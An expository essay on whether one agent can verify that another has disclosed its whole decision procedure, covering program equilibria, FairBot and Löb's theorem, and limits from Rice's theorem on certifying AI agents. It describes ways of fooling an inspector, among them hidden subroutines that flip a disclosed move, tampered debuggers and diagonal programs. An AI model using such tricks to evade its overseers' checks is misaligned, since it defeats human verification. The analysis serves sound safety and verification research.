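# Whether one agent can verify that another has disclosed its whole decision procedure

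## What an agent would have to show to disclose its whole decision procedure

An agent's decision procedure is everything in it that affects what it chooses: its code, its stored data, and the machinery that runs them. A thermostat's procedure is short. A company's includes its bylaws and the habits of the people who apply them. A neural network's may consist of a few hundred lines of code and several billion stored numbers, and the numbers do most to shape the output. An agent can sometimes gain by showing another agent how it decides, if the other has reason to trust what it sees. Game theorists study what agents could achieve together by doing this, cryptographers study how one party can convince another that a statement is true, and computability theorists have proved limits on what anyone can learn by reading a program.

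The disclosing agent reveals its decision procedure, and the inspector checks the disclosure. Cryptographers would call them the "prover" and the "verifier". *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a scheme in which a prover commits irrevocably to some secret information and can then prove statements about it to verifiers. A verifier who accepts such a proof learns something about the committed information, but not whether the prover also acts on other information. This is a large part of what makes a *whole* decision procedure hard to disclose.

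### Why an agent would disclose, and why the inspector would doubt it

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the Rand Corporation around 1950, usually get the credit for the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Let the payoffs to a player be these:

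| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (mutual cooperation) | 0 (exploited cooperation) |
| **Player defects** | 5 (temptation) | 1 (mutual defection) |

Against a cooperator, defection pays 5 and cooperation 3. Against a defector, defection pays 1 and cooperation 0. So defection is better whatever the other player does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The argument needs only the order of the four numbers; their sizes start to matter when a player has to weigh a chance of 3 against a risk of 0. (They also rule out one escape. A coin toss over who exploits whom would give each player 2.5 on average, which is still less than 3.)

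Disclosure helps only if the disclosed procedure gives the other player a reason to cooperate. If a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma proves that it will cooperate unconditionally, the other player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) states that no unilateral commitment brings the players to mutual cooperation in this game. A conditional commitment can, and the paper credits Kalai and colleagues with proposing in 2010 that agents tie their actions to one another's commitments. However, the agents then have to reveal their commitment strategies, or even their models' source code, which may be impractical.

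The benefit of disclosure is easiest to see when the players move in turn, as in David Hume's example of two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, and each could use the other's help. Whoever helps today has to rely on the other's gratitude tomorrow, after the other has already benefited. So neither helps, and both lose their harvests. With the payoffs above, once the first player has cooperated, the second gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. The first player foresees this and defects, and each gets 1.

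Now suppose the second player follows a fixed rule, "make the move that the first player made", and the first player knows it. The first player gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The second player then gets 3 instead of the 1 it would have had otherwise, which is its reason to disclose the rule.

The same table gives a reason for doubt, since a second player that hands over the imitation rule and then defects gets 5 and leaves the first player with 0. An honest imitator and a cheat would hand over the same text, so the inspector cannot tell from the text alone which one it faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about intentions: why should anyone expect a player to carry out an intention it has shown if it would benefit by ignoring it?

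Sometimes nobody needs to look inside the agent. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments whose breach an observer can detect by watching the game, such as a promise not to use a certain action. Courts or the threat of a lost reputation can enforce such promises. In the farmers' game, a fine of more than 2 for failing to return help would be enough, because the neighbour would then get less than 3 (5 minus the fine) by not helping, compared with 3 by helping. The first farmer would need no theory of how the neighbour decides.

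Some commitments concern how an agent decides, and one pair of moves reveals little about that. An observer who sees two programs cooperate cannot tell whether one of them cooperates with everybody or is a conditional cooperator, a program that cooperates only when it establishes that the other will. Sauerberg and Oesterheld discuss players who promise to send representatives with altered aims. To make the promise credible, a player would have to open the representative's decision making to close scrutiny. They think such scrutiny is unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own minds.

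### How much of each other the players can see

Ordinary game theory assumes that players are opaque, meaning that one player's change of strategy does not affect the strategies the others use (Capraro and Halpern 2016). Capraro and Halpern study "translucent" players, who believe that a switch may be visible. For example, a player who decides to defect may expect the other to sense his guilt. Firms and countries that deliberate in public may be more transparent than individual people. Players are most transparent in a program game, where each submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that defection is dominant for opaque players, while designers can write mutually readable programs that cooperate and that no defector can exploit.

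Results of this kind assume that each program already has the right text. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) state in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that their theorems hold where each institution has full visibility into the other's "true operating procedures". In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call the premise that each program receives its opponent's exact program "a strong descriptive assumption", and write that access is partial in most practical settings. One agent may be able to question a deployed AI model without seeing its weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour), or may know little more than that the other agent comes from the same company. These limits don't make the theorems wrong, but the theorems describe what agents can do after a successful disclosure and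 leave open what would make a disclosure succeed.

### What the inspector wants to know

An agent can easily send another agent a program, but it is difficult to convince the recipient that the sender is running that program and no other. The sender would need some way to show which source code it is executing now and which it will execute later.

Showing which program an agent is running now does not show which program it will run when it makes its move. An agent might run the imitation rule during the inspection and load something else before the move. The inspected code is evidence about the later code only if the inspector also knows what could replace it in the meantime. The philosopher Peter Danielson treats a conditional strategy as a fixed algorithm that defines a kind of player, where others had treated it as an intention that a player forms during the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia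 of Philosophy concludes that transparent agents may do better if they can bind themselves to irrevocable "action protocols". That would settle which program runs later, but the inspector would then have to verify that the protocol is irrevocable.

For either point in time, the inspector needs the disclosure to be faithful, meaning that what the agent disclosed is what runs. The disclosure should also be exhaustive, meaning that nothing undisclosed bears on the decision. And the inspector has to work out what the disclosed procedure will do. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. To see this, go back to the game in which the players take turns, let the inspector move first, and write the imitation rule in two lines:

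1. Set the move to "defect".
2. If the inspector cooperated, change the move to "cooperate".

Suppose that the running copy lacks line 2. The agent then always defects, and the disclosure is not faithful. It is still exhaustive, because the only thing that bears on the choice is line 1, and the inspector has line 1. Nor has the inspector misread anything: the two lines on the page would indeed repay cooperation. (A cruder fraud, in which the agent shows one program and runs an entirely different one, breaks faithfulness and exhaustiveness together, which makes it easy to mistake them for a single requirement.)

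Next, suppose both lines run exactly as shown, but the agent has withheld a third line that changes the move to "defect" on Tuesdays. The disclosure is faithful, and the inspector knows what the disclosed lines do, but the inspector will get 0 on a Tuesday. The third line is a hidden subroutine, an undisclosed part of the procedure that can change the choice. Withheld data can also change the choice. If line 2 looked up the inspector's name in a stored list of partners worth repaying, an agent that showed all its code but withheld the list would have left out what determines whether it repays the inspector.

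A hidden subroutine needs memory to store it and computing power to run it, so an inspector might care about an agent's hardware even after finding no problem in its code. Undeclared resources are memory or computing power that the inspector does not know the agent has. As long as the agent may have some, it could be running a hidden subroutine even if the inspector finds nothing wrong in everything the agent declared.

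The remaining failure can occur even when the agent discloses everything. Suppose the agent runs only what it disclosed, but line 2 now contains a long calculation. If the inspector cooperated, the agent squares a certain starting number several billion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 600-digit number. It cooperates if the last remainder is even. Without the factors of the 600-digit number, no known method is much faster than doing the squarings one after another. An inspector with a minute to choose its move therefore doesn't know what the agent will do, even though the disclosure is faithful and complete.

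Even a less contrived procedure can be too hard to inspect, because difficulty depends on how much effort the inspector can spend. Critch and colleagues consider an inspecting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. They pair it with a program that does nothing except defect. If the inspecting program searches only proofs of up to 10 characters, it finds none, cooperates, and gets the worst payoff. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Difficulty can also hurt honest agents. A program that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will cooperate will defect against "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse efficiently, even if that code would have cooperated.

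An inspector that does not receive the whole procedure at once can put queries to the disclosing agent. A query is a single question, such as a request for the content of one storage address. For the imitation rule, it would seem enough to ask two queries about behaviour, one about what the agent does after cooperation and one about what it does after defection. The answers are useful only if whatever answers the queries will also play the game, and responds to a test as it would to the real game.

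### Three regresses

Some obstacles to disclosure are regresses, in which each answer raises the same question again. In the regress of mutual prediction, one agent's choice depends on its prediction of the other's choice, which depends on the other's prediction of the first agent's choice, and so on. In the regress of levels, a further procedure governs when the disclosed procedure applies or what may rewrite it, and another procedure may govern that one. In the regress of evidence, the check that the inspector relies on needs its own check.

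Mutual prediction can fail even when both disclosures are perfect. The farmers' game avoided this problem because only the second player had a conditional rule. If both players choose at once and each has such a rule, the rules may not determine what either player does. If one rule is "do the same as the other" and the other is "do the opposite of the other", no pair of moves satisfies both. If both rules are "do the same", two pairs of moves satisfy them, and nothing selects between the two. Programs that try to follow such rules by running each other may loop forever. Programs that look for proofs seem to face a similar standstill, which Levine describes as each program waiting to prove something about the other while the other also waits.

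Nigel Howard, an early student of conditional strategies, avoided the regress by stipulation. His hierarchy of games starts with the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose plain moves. In each higher game, one player has rules for responding to whatever the other could choose in the game below, while the other player's options stay the same. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, becomes an equilibrium once one player has rules for responding to the other's rules. But the hierarchy includes no rule for how two actual players would settle which level to play at, or which of them takes the higher place.

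An inspector that asks what code the agent might run later faces a regress of levels. Suppose the agent discloses the imitation rule and a small manager program that loads the rule when the stakes are low and something else when they are high. The inspector then has to ask what could replace the manager. A finite machine has only finitely many levels, so the series ends, but the inspector has no reason to believe that the level it has just examined is the last.

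An inspector observes a running machine through instruments. If the inspector reads the agent's memory with a debugger (a program that displays what another program is doing), a cheat can alter the debugger instead of the memory, or alter the signal on its way to the screen. The inspector could use a second debugger to examine the first, but would then have to check whether the second had been altered.

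## Two programs that read each other's code

The regress of mutual prediction is easiest to study when both agents are programs, because each program can receive the other's whole code as input. Suppose for now that the code each receives is accurate and complete. Whether two conditional cooperators cooperate when they meet is then a mathematical question, and for several kinds of program, they do.

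### A program that cooperates only with its own copy

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move, and the moves determine the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the first cooperative solution to McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 (not the Nigel Howard of the hierarchy of games). Rubinstein found it again in 1998, as did Tennenholtz (2004) in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

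Tennenholtz starts from an idea of John von Neumann's, that a program is a set of instructions and also a file, which programs can read and compare with other files. The solution uses both roles:

```
if the other program's text is the same as this program's text:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. Now let one player submit anything else. The texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Either is worse than 3, so neither player has a reason to switch. The regress never starts, because neither program predicts anything. It compares two files, which always takes a finite time. (To make the comparison a program needs its own text. Either the computer supplies it, or the programmer writes a "quine", a program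 that can reproduce its own text.)

The same trick supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that if players could produce a set of payoffs by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, then some program equilibrium gives them those payoffs, provided each player gets at least its floor. A player's floor is the most it could still get if the others did their best to keep its payoff low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's floor is 1.

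In *49*, a podcast interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so the first player has no reason to deviate if the second's program plays its part when the texts match and defects when they don't. Programs that read each other's code can therefore sustain unequal arrangements like this one as well as mutual cooperation.

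A bigger practical problem is that the two texts have to be identical. An extra space breaks the match, as does a comment that has no effect on what the program does, or a rewording such as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but people who write longer programs separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to write the same one.

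Nakayama loosened the test in J. V. Howard's program so that it recognises a family of similar programs as well as exact copies. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider giving the program a list of approved texts, but somebody has to work out in advance which texts belong on the list, and the program still can't judge one that isn't on it. Cruder tests can be worse than none. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs checked whether the opponent's text contained a particular word. The winner, as he remembers it, contained such words and defected anyway.

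### Programs that run each other

A program could avoid these problems by checking what the other program does instead of how its author wrote it. The obvious way is to run it:

```
run the other program on this program's text
make the same move
```

This is the imitation rule from the farmers' game, except that it copies a simulated move instead of the first player's actual move. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. If one player submits the imitator first and the other player knows this, the other player has the same reason to cooperate as the first player had in the farmers' game.

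If both players submit the imitator, neither program ever chooses a move. Call the two copies A and B. To choose its move, A runs B on A's text. B starts by running A on B's text, and this second A starts by running B again, so no call ever finishes. On a real computer, the unfinished calls accumulate until they fill the memory and the program crashes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress by adding one line at the top. His program cooperates outright with some small probability ε, here 0.05:

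```
with probability 0.05: cooperate and stop
run the other program on this program's text
make the same move
```

When two copies of this "grounded" program, A and B, meet, A cooperates outright one time in twenty, without looking at B. Otherwise it runs B, which makes its own random draw and either cooperates outright or runs A again, and so on. Eventually some copy in the chain cooperates outright. The copy running it gets "cooperate" as the result and makes the same move, as does each copy above that one, so A cooperates however long the chain is. B has its own chain, which ends the same way.

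If A's own run counts as the first call, the chain has exactly n calls with probability 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.05. The average length is 1/0.05, or 20 calls. The chain has no fixed upper limit, but the chance of more than 100 calls is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that it never ends is zero.

The unconditional line gives the other player something to exploit, so ε has to be small enough. A program that always defects against the grounded program gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, well short of 3. The other player could also try defecting only some of the time. If its program cooperates with probability p, the grounded program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, and the other player's average payoff comes to

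1.2 + 2.75p − 0.95p²

This rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, where it reaches 3, so full cooperation is the best reply. The same calculation for other values of ε shows that full cooperation stays best up to ε = 1/3. Beyond that, a player does better by slipping in an occasional defection. (The limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note has a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, and there the limit is 2/3.)

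Oesterheld compares the grounded program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost call corresponds to the first round and the actual move to the last. A program receives the same input when it is simulated as when it plays the game, so it can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game except by chance. The grounded program also doesn't need to analyze the code it runs. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) count this as a practical advantage when the opponent is something like a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

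The method is harder to apply with three players. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each call then starts 1.9 further calls on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. A standard branching-process calculation shows that only one run in nineteen would ever finish. A program could instead simulate just one of the others, chosen at random, but that may not reveal which player to punish. If the simulated player 2 defects, it may be doing so unprovoked or to punish player 3.

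Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so every level is closer to stopping than the one above it. This recovers essentially the whole range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, and they prove that simulation-based programs can't cover that range without shared random numbers.

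### Programs that search for proofs

A program can also reason about the other program without running it. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot:

```
search for a proof that the other program cooperates with this one
if there is such a proof: cooperate
else: defect
```

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. If those axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never gets 0, because it would cooperate with a defector only if it found a proof of a false statement.

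FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though neither has a line of code for going first. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, and it rests on a theorem in logic that few people outside the subject know. When Critch and colleagues put a similar question to about 100 computer science students and faculty members, around 95% expected the programs to run out of time searching for a proof and defect.

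Write □P for "P is provable", meaning that a proof of P from the axioms exists. Löb's theorem is then:

*If the axioms prove "□P → P", then they prove P.*

The part in quotation marks looks harmless. Surely a sound system could establish, for any P, that P is true if it is provable? By Löb's theorem it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If the axioms proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", they would also prove the hypothesis itself, which would be very bad news if the hypothesis were false. (Put a plain contradiction in place of P, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this kind can't prove that it is consistent.)

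For the two FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

1. The first program cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. So □(A and B) → (A and B). This argument used nothing except the texts of the two programs, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce it.
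5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Their source code doesn't have to match. One FairBot can be written in C++ and the other in Python, as long as step 1 holds for both.

All the work happens in step 5, so it is worth seeing why Löb's theorem is true. Let M be "both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing a sentence that refers to itself, and they can use it to construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then M". Critch and colleagues describe the proof in words, roughly like this:

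1. Suppose that Ψ is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms also prove that Ψ is provable. Combined with Ψ itself, this yields a proof of M.
2. The axioms already prove that if M is provable, M is true (step 4 of the previous argument). So if Ψ is provable, then M.
3. That last sentence is equivalent to Ψ, so the axioms have now proved Ψ.
4. Ψ is therefore provable, and by step 2, M is true.

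The proof needs only one fact about each program, that finding a proof would make it cooperate, and one sentence that refers to itself. It doesn't require tracing either program's search. Most people expect the search to fail because they picture each program tracing the other's search, which traces the first program's search, and so on.

The same argument can also lead two programs to defect. The previous section described a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it with a large enough search limit both find such a proof and defect, even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions may likewise be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they show each other how they make decisions,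 they may start to defect. They would do better to change their policies first, so that each cooperates once it has evidence that the other will.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. To fix this weakness, Barasz and colleagues construct PrudentBot, which requires a second proof before it cooperates, showing that the other program would defect against one that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test. FairBot passes, but proving that it does requires an extra axiom, that the original axioms are consistent. This is because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only when there is no proof that the defector will cooperate, and nobody can show that no such proof exists without assuming consistency. When the search for the second proof includes that assumption, PrudentBot cooperates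 with FairBot and with its own copies. An inspector that has the code can therefore tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one, which an observer of a single pair of moves can't do.

### Proofs of limited length

The version of FairBot that Barasz and colleagues analyse can search through proofs of any length. If no proof exists, the search never ends, and whether one exists is in general undecidable (no program answers correctly in every case). Critch limits each program to proofs of at most k characters. The program checks every possible proof up to that length and defects if none shows that the other program cooperates, so it always halts. However, Löb's theorem as it stands no longer settles what the program does, because the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and that proof might be longer than k characters.

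Critch's paper closes this gap with a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let □ₖ mean "provable in at most k characters". If the axioms prove, for all k at once, that □ₖp(k) → p(k), then they prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. The premise holds because a FairBot cooperates exactly when there is a short enough proof of cooperation.

The proof fits within the limit of k characters once k is large enough. A single proof of fixed length covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k requires writing that k down. The length of a number grows only with its logarithm, so a limit of a billion characters, for example, takes ten digits to write. As k grows, it therefore soon exceeds the length of the proof. If k is too small for any proof to fit, both programs defect.

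The two limits don't have to be equal, and the programs don't have to be FairBots. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. The proof is allowed to be somewhat longer when the other program's text is longer. Any two fair programs cooperate once both limits are high enough.

The search is still slow, because a program that tries all strings in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that a program need not search in that order. If both programs try the proof of the cooperation theorem first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This answer is reasonable, but it brings back some of the need for prior agreement, since the details of the proof depend on how the programmers built the two programs. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that a pair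 of these programs, using practical search methods, could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, but they left the problem open. Duclaux and colleagues published a machine-checked treatment of such programs in 2026.

Oesterheld showed in a 2022 note that the grounded program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it is provable that the grounded program will. The grounded program cooperates whenever FairBot does, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. So if it is provable that the grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate. From this implication, Löb's theorem gives a proof that the grounded program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too. PrudentBot can join them if its second test tolerates the grounded program's occasional cooperation with a defector, but the copy-matching program can't, because it defects against all of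 them. Players who have never communicated can therefore still get 3 each, even if they chose quite different ways of ending the regress.

### The text that the program reads and the program that runs

All of this assumes that the disclosure is accurate and complete. In their pseudocode, Critch and colleagues represent each agent as a program and a separate text labelled as its source, and they stipulate that the text is a valid copy of the program. To play the game, the computer runs each agent's program with the other agent's text as input. The payoffs depend on the programs, but the proofs are about the texts, so the proofs apply to the payoffs only under that stipulation.

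Suppose the disclosing agent hands over the text of FairBot and really does run FairBot, which stores its choice in a variable called `move`. The agent then runs one more line, which it has not disclosed:

```
if move == "cooperate": move = "defect"
```

The inspector, an honest FairBot, reads the disclosed text, finds the proof, and cooperates. The disclosing agent's FairBot also finds a proof and sets its move to "cooperate", but the extra line then changes the move to "defect". The disclosing agent gets 5 and the inspector gets 0.

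The proof that the two disclosed programs cooperate with each other is still valid. The hidden subroutine depends on it, because without a proof the inspector would have defected and the cheat would have got 1. The disclosure is accurate but incomplete. If the inspector had also received the extra line, it would have found no proof of cooperation, defected, and got 1. FairBot is protected against exploitation only when its opponent is the program whose text it receives.

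Neither a longer search nor simulation would have helped the inspector, because a grounded program would have run only the disclosed text, which cooperates. A copy-matching program would have defected, because FairBot's text differs from its own. But a cheat could fool the copy-matching program too, by disclosing an exact copy of that program's text and running the extra line afterwards.

Tennenholtz's original set-up blocks this trick. Both players hand their programs to a shared computer, which compares the files and then runs those same files. If a player adds the extra line, the files no longer match and the other program defects. The players have to trust the computer instead of each other's disclosures.

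Even then, the move a program chooses may not be carried out. Tennenholtz notes that the computer runs the programs to determine the moves, but need not be the authority that carries them out. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. If the disk's owner carries out the decision, the owner can let the program output "cooperate" and then keep the disk closed. This has the same effect as the extra line, but happens outside the files that the computer compared.

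## A program that asks for its inspector's verdict and does the opposite

Suppose an agent discloses its whole decision procedure, its machine runs only that program, and the agent makes whatever move the program outputs. The inspector still has to work out what the program will do. Some inspectors are better at this than others, but each fails on some program, and anyone who knows the inspector's code can write one it fails on.

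Let the inspector be a program too. It reads another program's text and either certifies that the program will cooperate or refuses to certify it. It is sound if it certifies only programs that do cooperate. The disclosing agent submits this:

```
run the inspector on this program's text
if the inspector certifies that this program cooperates: defect
else: cooperate
```

An inspector that is sound and always gives an answer must refuse to certify this program, because if it did certify it, the program would defect and the certificate would be false. After the refusal, the program reaches its last line and cooperates, so the inspector has refused to certify a program that cooperates.

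A second inspector could easily certify this program by running the first inspector and seeing it refuse. But the disclosing agent can write a new program whose first line calls the second inspector, which then fails in the same way. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that takes any inspector and constructs a case on which it fails. An inspector that must predict either "cooperates" or "defects" is wrong about the program built to consult it, whichever answer it picks. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove the same result for AI agents that ask a computer to run programs for them. They show that any predictor that always answers "safe" or "unsafe" is wrong about some agent that consults it first.

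An agent trying to score well would not submit the diagonal program. Suppose the inspector cooperates with the programs it certifies and defects against the rest. If it refuses to certify the diagonal program, the program cooperates, so the inspector gets 5 and the disclosing agent gets 0. An agent that simply defected would have got 1. The argument matters because it shows that no inspector can be sound, always answer, and recognise every cooperator.

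### How a program can refer to its own text

The first line of the diagonal program uses the program's own text. If the program had to contain a full copy of itself, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this with a template that has a blank in it:

```
t = "____"
own_text = t, with a copy of t written into its blank
run the inspector on own_text
if the inspector certifies that own_text cooperates: defect
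else: cooperate
```

Now copy these five lines, with the blank still empty, into the blank. When the finished program runs, `t` holds the five lines with an empty blank. The second line writes those five lines into their own blank, which produces exactly the text of the program that is running. The program contains only one copy of the template, and the blank in that copy is empty, so there is no regress. (A real programming language needs some extra care with quotation marks.)

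Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a programmer can write any program to use its own text. For any program m that expects two inputs, there is a program m\* that does, on every input x, whatever m would do if it received the text of m\* and x. The diagonal program must also contain the inspector's text in order to run it, so it is somewhat longer than the inspector it defeats.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

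Alan Turing's halting problem, from 1936, is to find a method that can tell whether any given program eventually stops. Replacing the diagonal program's two moves with "stop" and "run forever" shows that no such method exists. The resulting program runs the supposed method on its own text, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the method is wrong about it.

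Anyone can still confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But if it is still running after a year, they don't know whether it will ever stop.

Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does (which output it gives for each input, if it gives one) and not on how its author wrote it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can tell correctly, in every case, which ones have it. "Cooperates with this opponent" is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word *defect*, which an inspector can check by reading.

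The proof turns one question into another. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard version, which for cooperation goes like this. Take any program M and input w, and write:

```
run M on w and ignore the result
cooperate
```

This program cooperates if M stops on w. Otherwise it never gets past its first line. An inspector that could always tell whether a program cooperates could therefore tell whether M stops on w, for any M and w, and nothing can do that. For a different property, the second line becomes a program that has the property. (This assumes that a program which never produces any output lacks it. If such a program has the property, the second line becomes a program that lacks it.)

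Rice's theorem also applies to repeated play. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats the whole history of an agent's dealings with its surroundings, including any random events, as the output of one long computation, so the theorem applies to any property of that history.

The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program. An inspector can still be right about any particular program, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between proving that a program will misbehave and proving that it won't.

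### Catching a violation and clearing a program

The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines that distinction. In it, a gatekeeper reads programs and decides which may run, under a rule such as "never perform the forbidden operation". The gatekeeper uses one rulebook for what it may permit and another for what it must forbid. A rulebook is checkable if every program it covers has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time, even if finding the certificate may take for ever.

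Such rulebooks cover exactly the confirmable properties. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually verifies it whenever it holds, and never verifies it when it doesn't. Halting is confirmable, because one can run the program and wait. Running for ever is not confirmable, because if it were, one could solve the halting problem by running both procedures side by side until one of them succeeded.

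Let the forbidden operation be defection, and let the program play an unlimited number of rounds. "Defects at some point" is confirmable. The certificate is the number of steps after which the program defects, and the inspector checks it by running the program for that long. "Never defects" is not confirmable. To see this, change the last line of the earlier program:

```
run M on w and ignore the result
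defect
```

This program keeps the rule exactly when M never stops on w. A rulebook that certified every program that keeps the rule would therefore identify every case in which M runs forever on w, which is impossible. So no checkable rulebook can clear every program that complies, although an inspector that watches long enough will catch every violator. Alfonseca and colleagues had used the same construction in 2021 to argue that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligent program would stay contained.

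The obstacle doesn't require an obscure program. One of Pérez-Acle's examples takes two lines:

```
for each even number from 4 upwards:
    if it is not the sum of two primes: defect
```

Anyone who can program can follow what this program does at each step. It eventually defects if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and otherwise never does. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but nobody has proved it. An inspector that ran the program for any practical length of time would see no defection. To certify that it never defects, an inspector would have to prove the conjecture. In a trial, the program passed all tests of up to a million steps. The same tests caught a control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, at step 1,001.

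What the inspector can confirm depends heavily on how the disclosing agent words its promise. The inspector can confirm "outputs *cooperate*" by running the program until the word appears, and for a single Prisoner's Dilemma this is all it needs to know. This holds even for the diagonal program. If the inspector works by running that program, the two will call each other without end, as two imitators do, so the program never cooperates and there is no cooperation for the inspector to miss.

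More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that an inspector can confirm a property of visible behaviour exactly when a finite record settles it, whatever the program does later, and a machine could list the possible records. "Has cooperated in round one" meets these conditions, but "never defects" doesn't, because the program may defect in the next round. If an agent promises to repay every favour eventually, with no deadline, the inspector can confirm neither that it keeps the promise nor that it breaks it. No finite record covers every future favour, and the agent may still repay any favour that is outstanding. Pérez-Acle advises people who write such rules to require something that the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

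### The program that a rulebook leaves out

The impossibility result says that every sound rulebook leaves out some program that keeps the rule. Pérez-Acle also shows how to write one:

```
search for a certificate, under this rulebook, that this program never defects
if there is one: defect
```

If the rulebook certified this program, the search would find the certificate and the program would defect, so a sound rulebook can't certify it. The search therefore never ends and the program never defects. The program consists of the code that checks certificates plus a fixed amount of extra code, so a rulebook of n bits omits a compliant program of about n bits. Adding that program to the rulebook produces a slightly longer rulebook, which omits another program. Any sound rulebook omits infinitely many compliant programs.

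Pérez-Acle built the omitted program for each of four simple certifiers, whose texts were 64 to 409 characters long. Each omitted program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its certifier. None of the four programs got a certificate, and none performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

A program that searches forever is useless as a partner because it keeps its promise only by never making a move. Franco and Gershenson give a version that acts, and it is easy to adapt to repeated play. In each round, the program runs the certification method on its own text for as many steps as there have been rounds, so every round takes finite time. The program defects if the method certifies it within those steps and cooperates otherwise. A sound method never certifies the program, so the program cooperates in every round.

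A reader who trusts the method can see that this program will always cooperate. The method can't establish this itself because the reader's reasoning assumes that the method is sound, and the method lacks that assumption. PrudentBot similarly had to assume that its axioms were consistent. An inspector that adds the soundness assumption can certify this program, but it will then fail to certify another program of the same kind.

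### What a time limit changes

Real players have deadlines, so suppose the program has to move within T steps and the inspector wants to know whether it will defect within that time. The inspector can then always find out by running the program for T steps.

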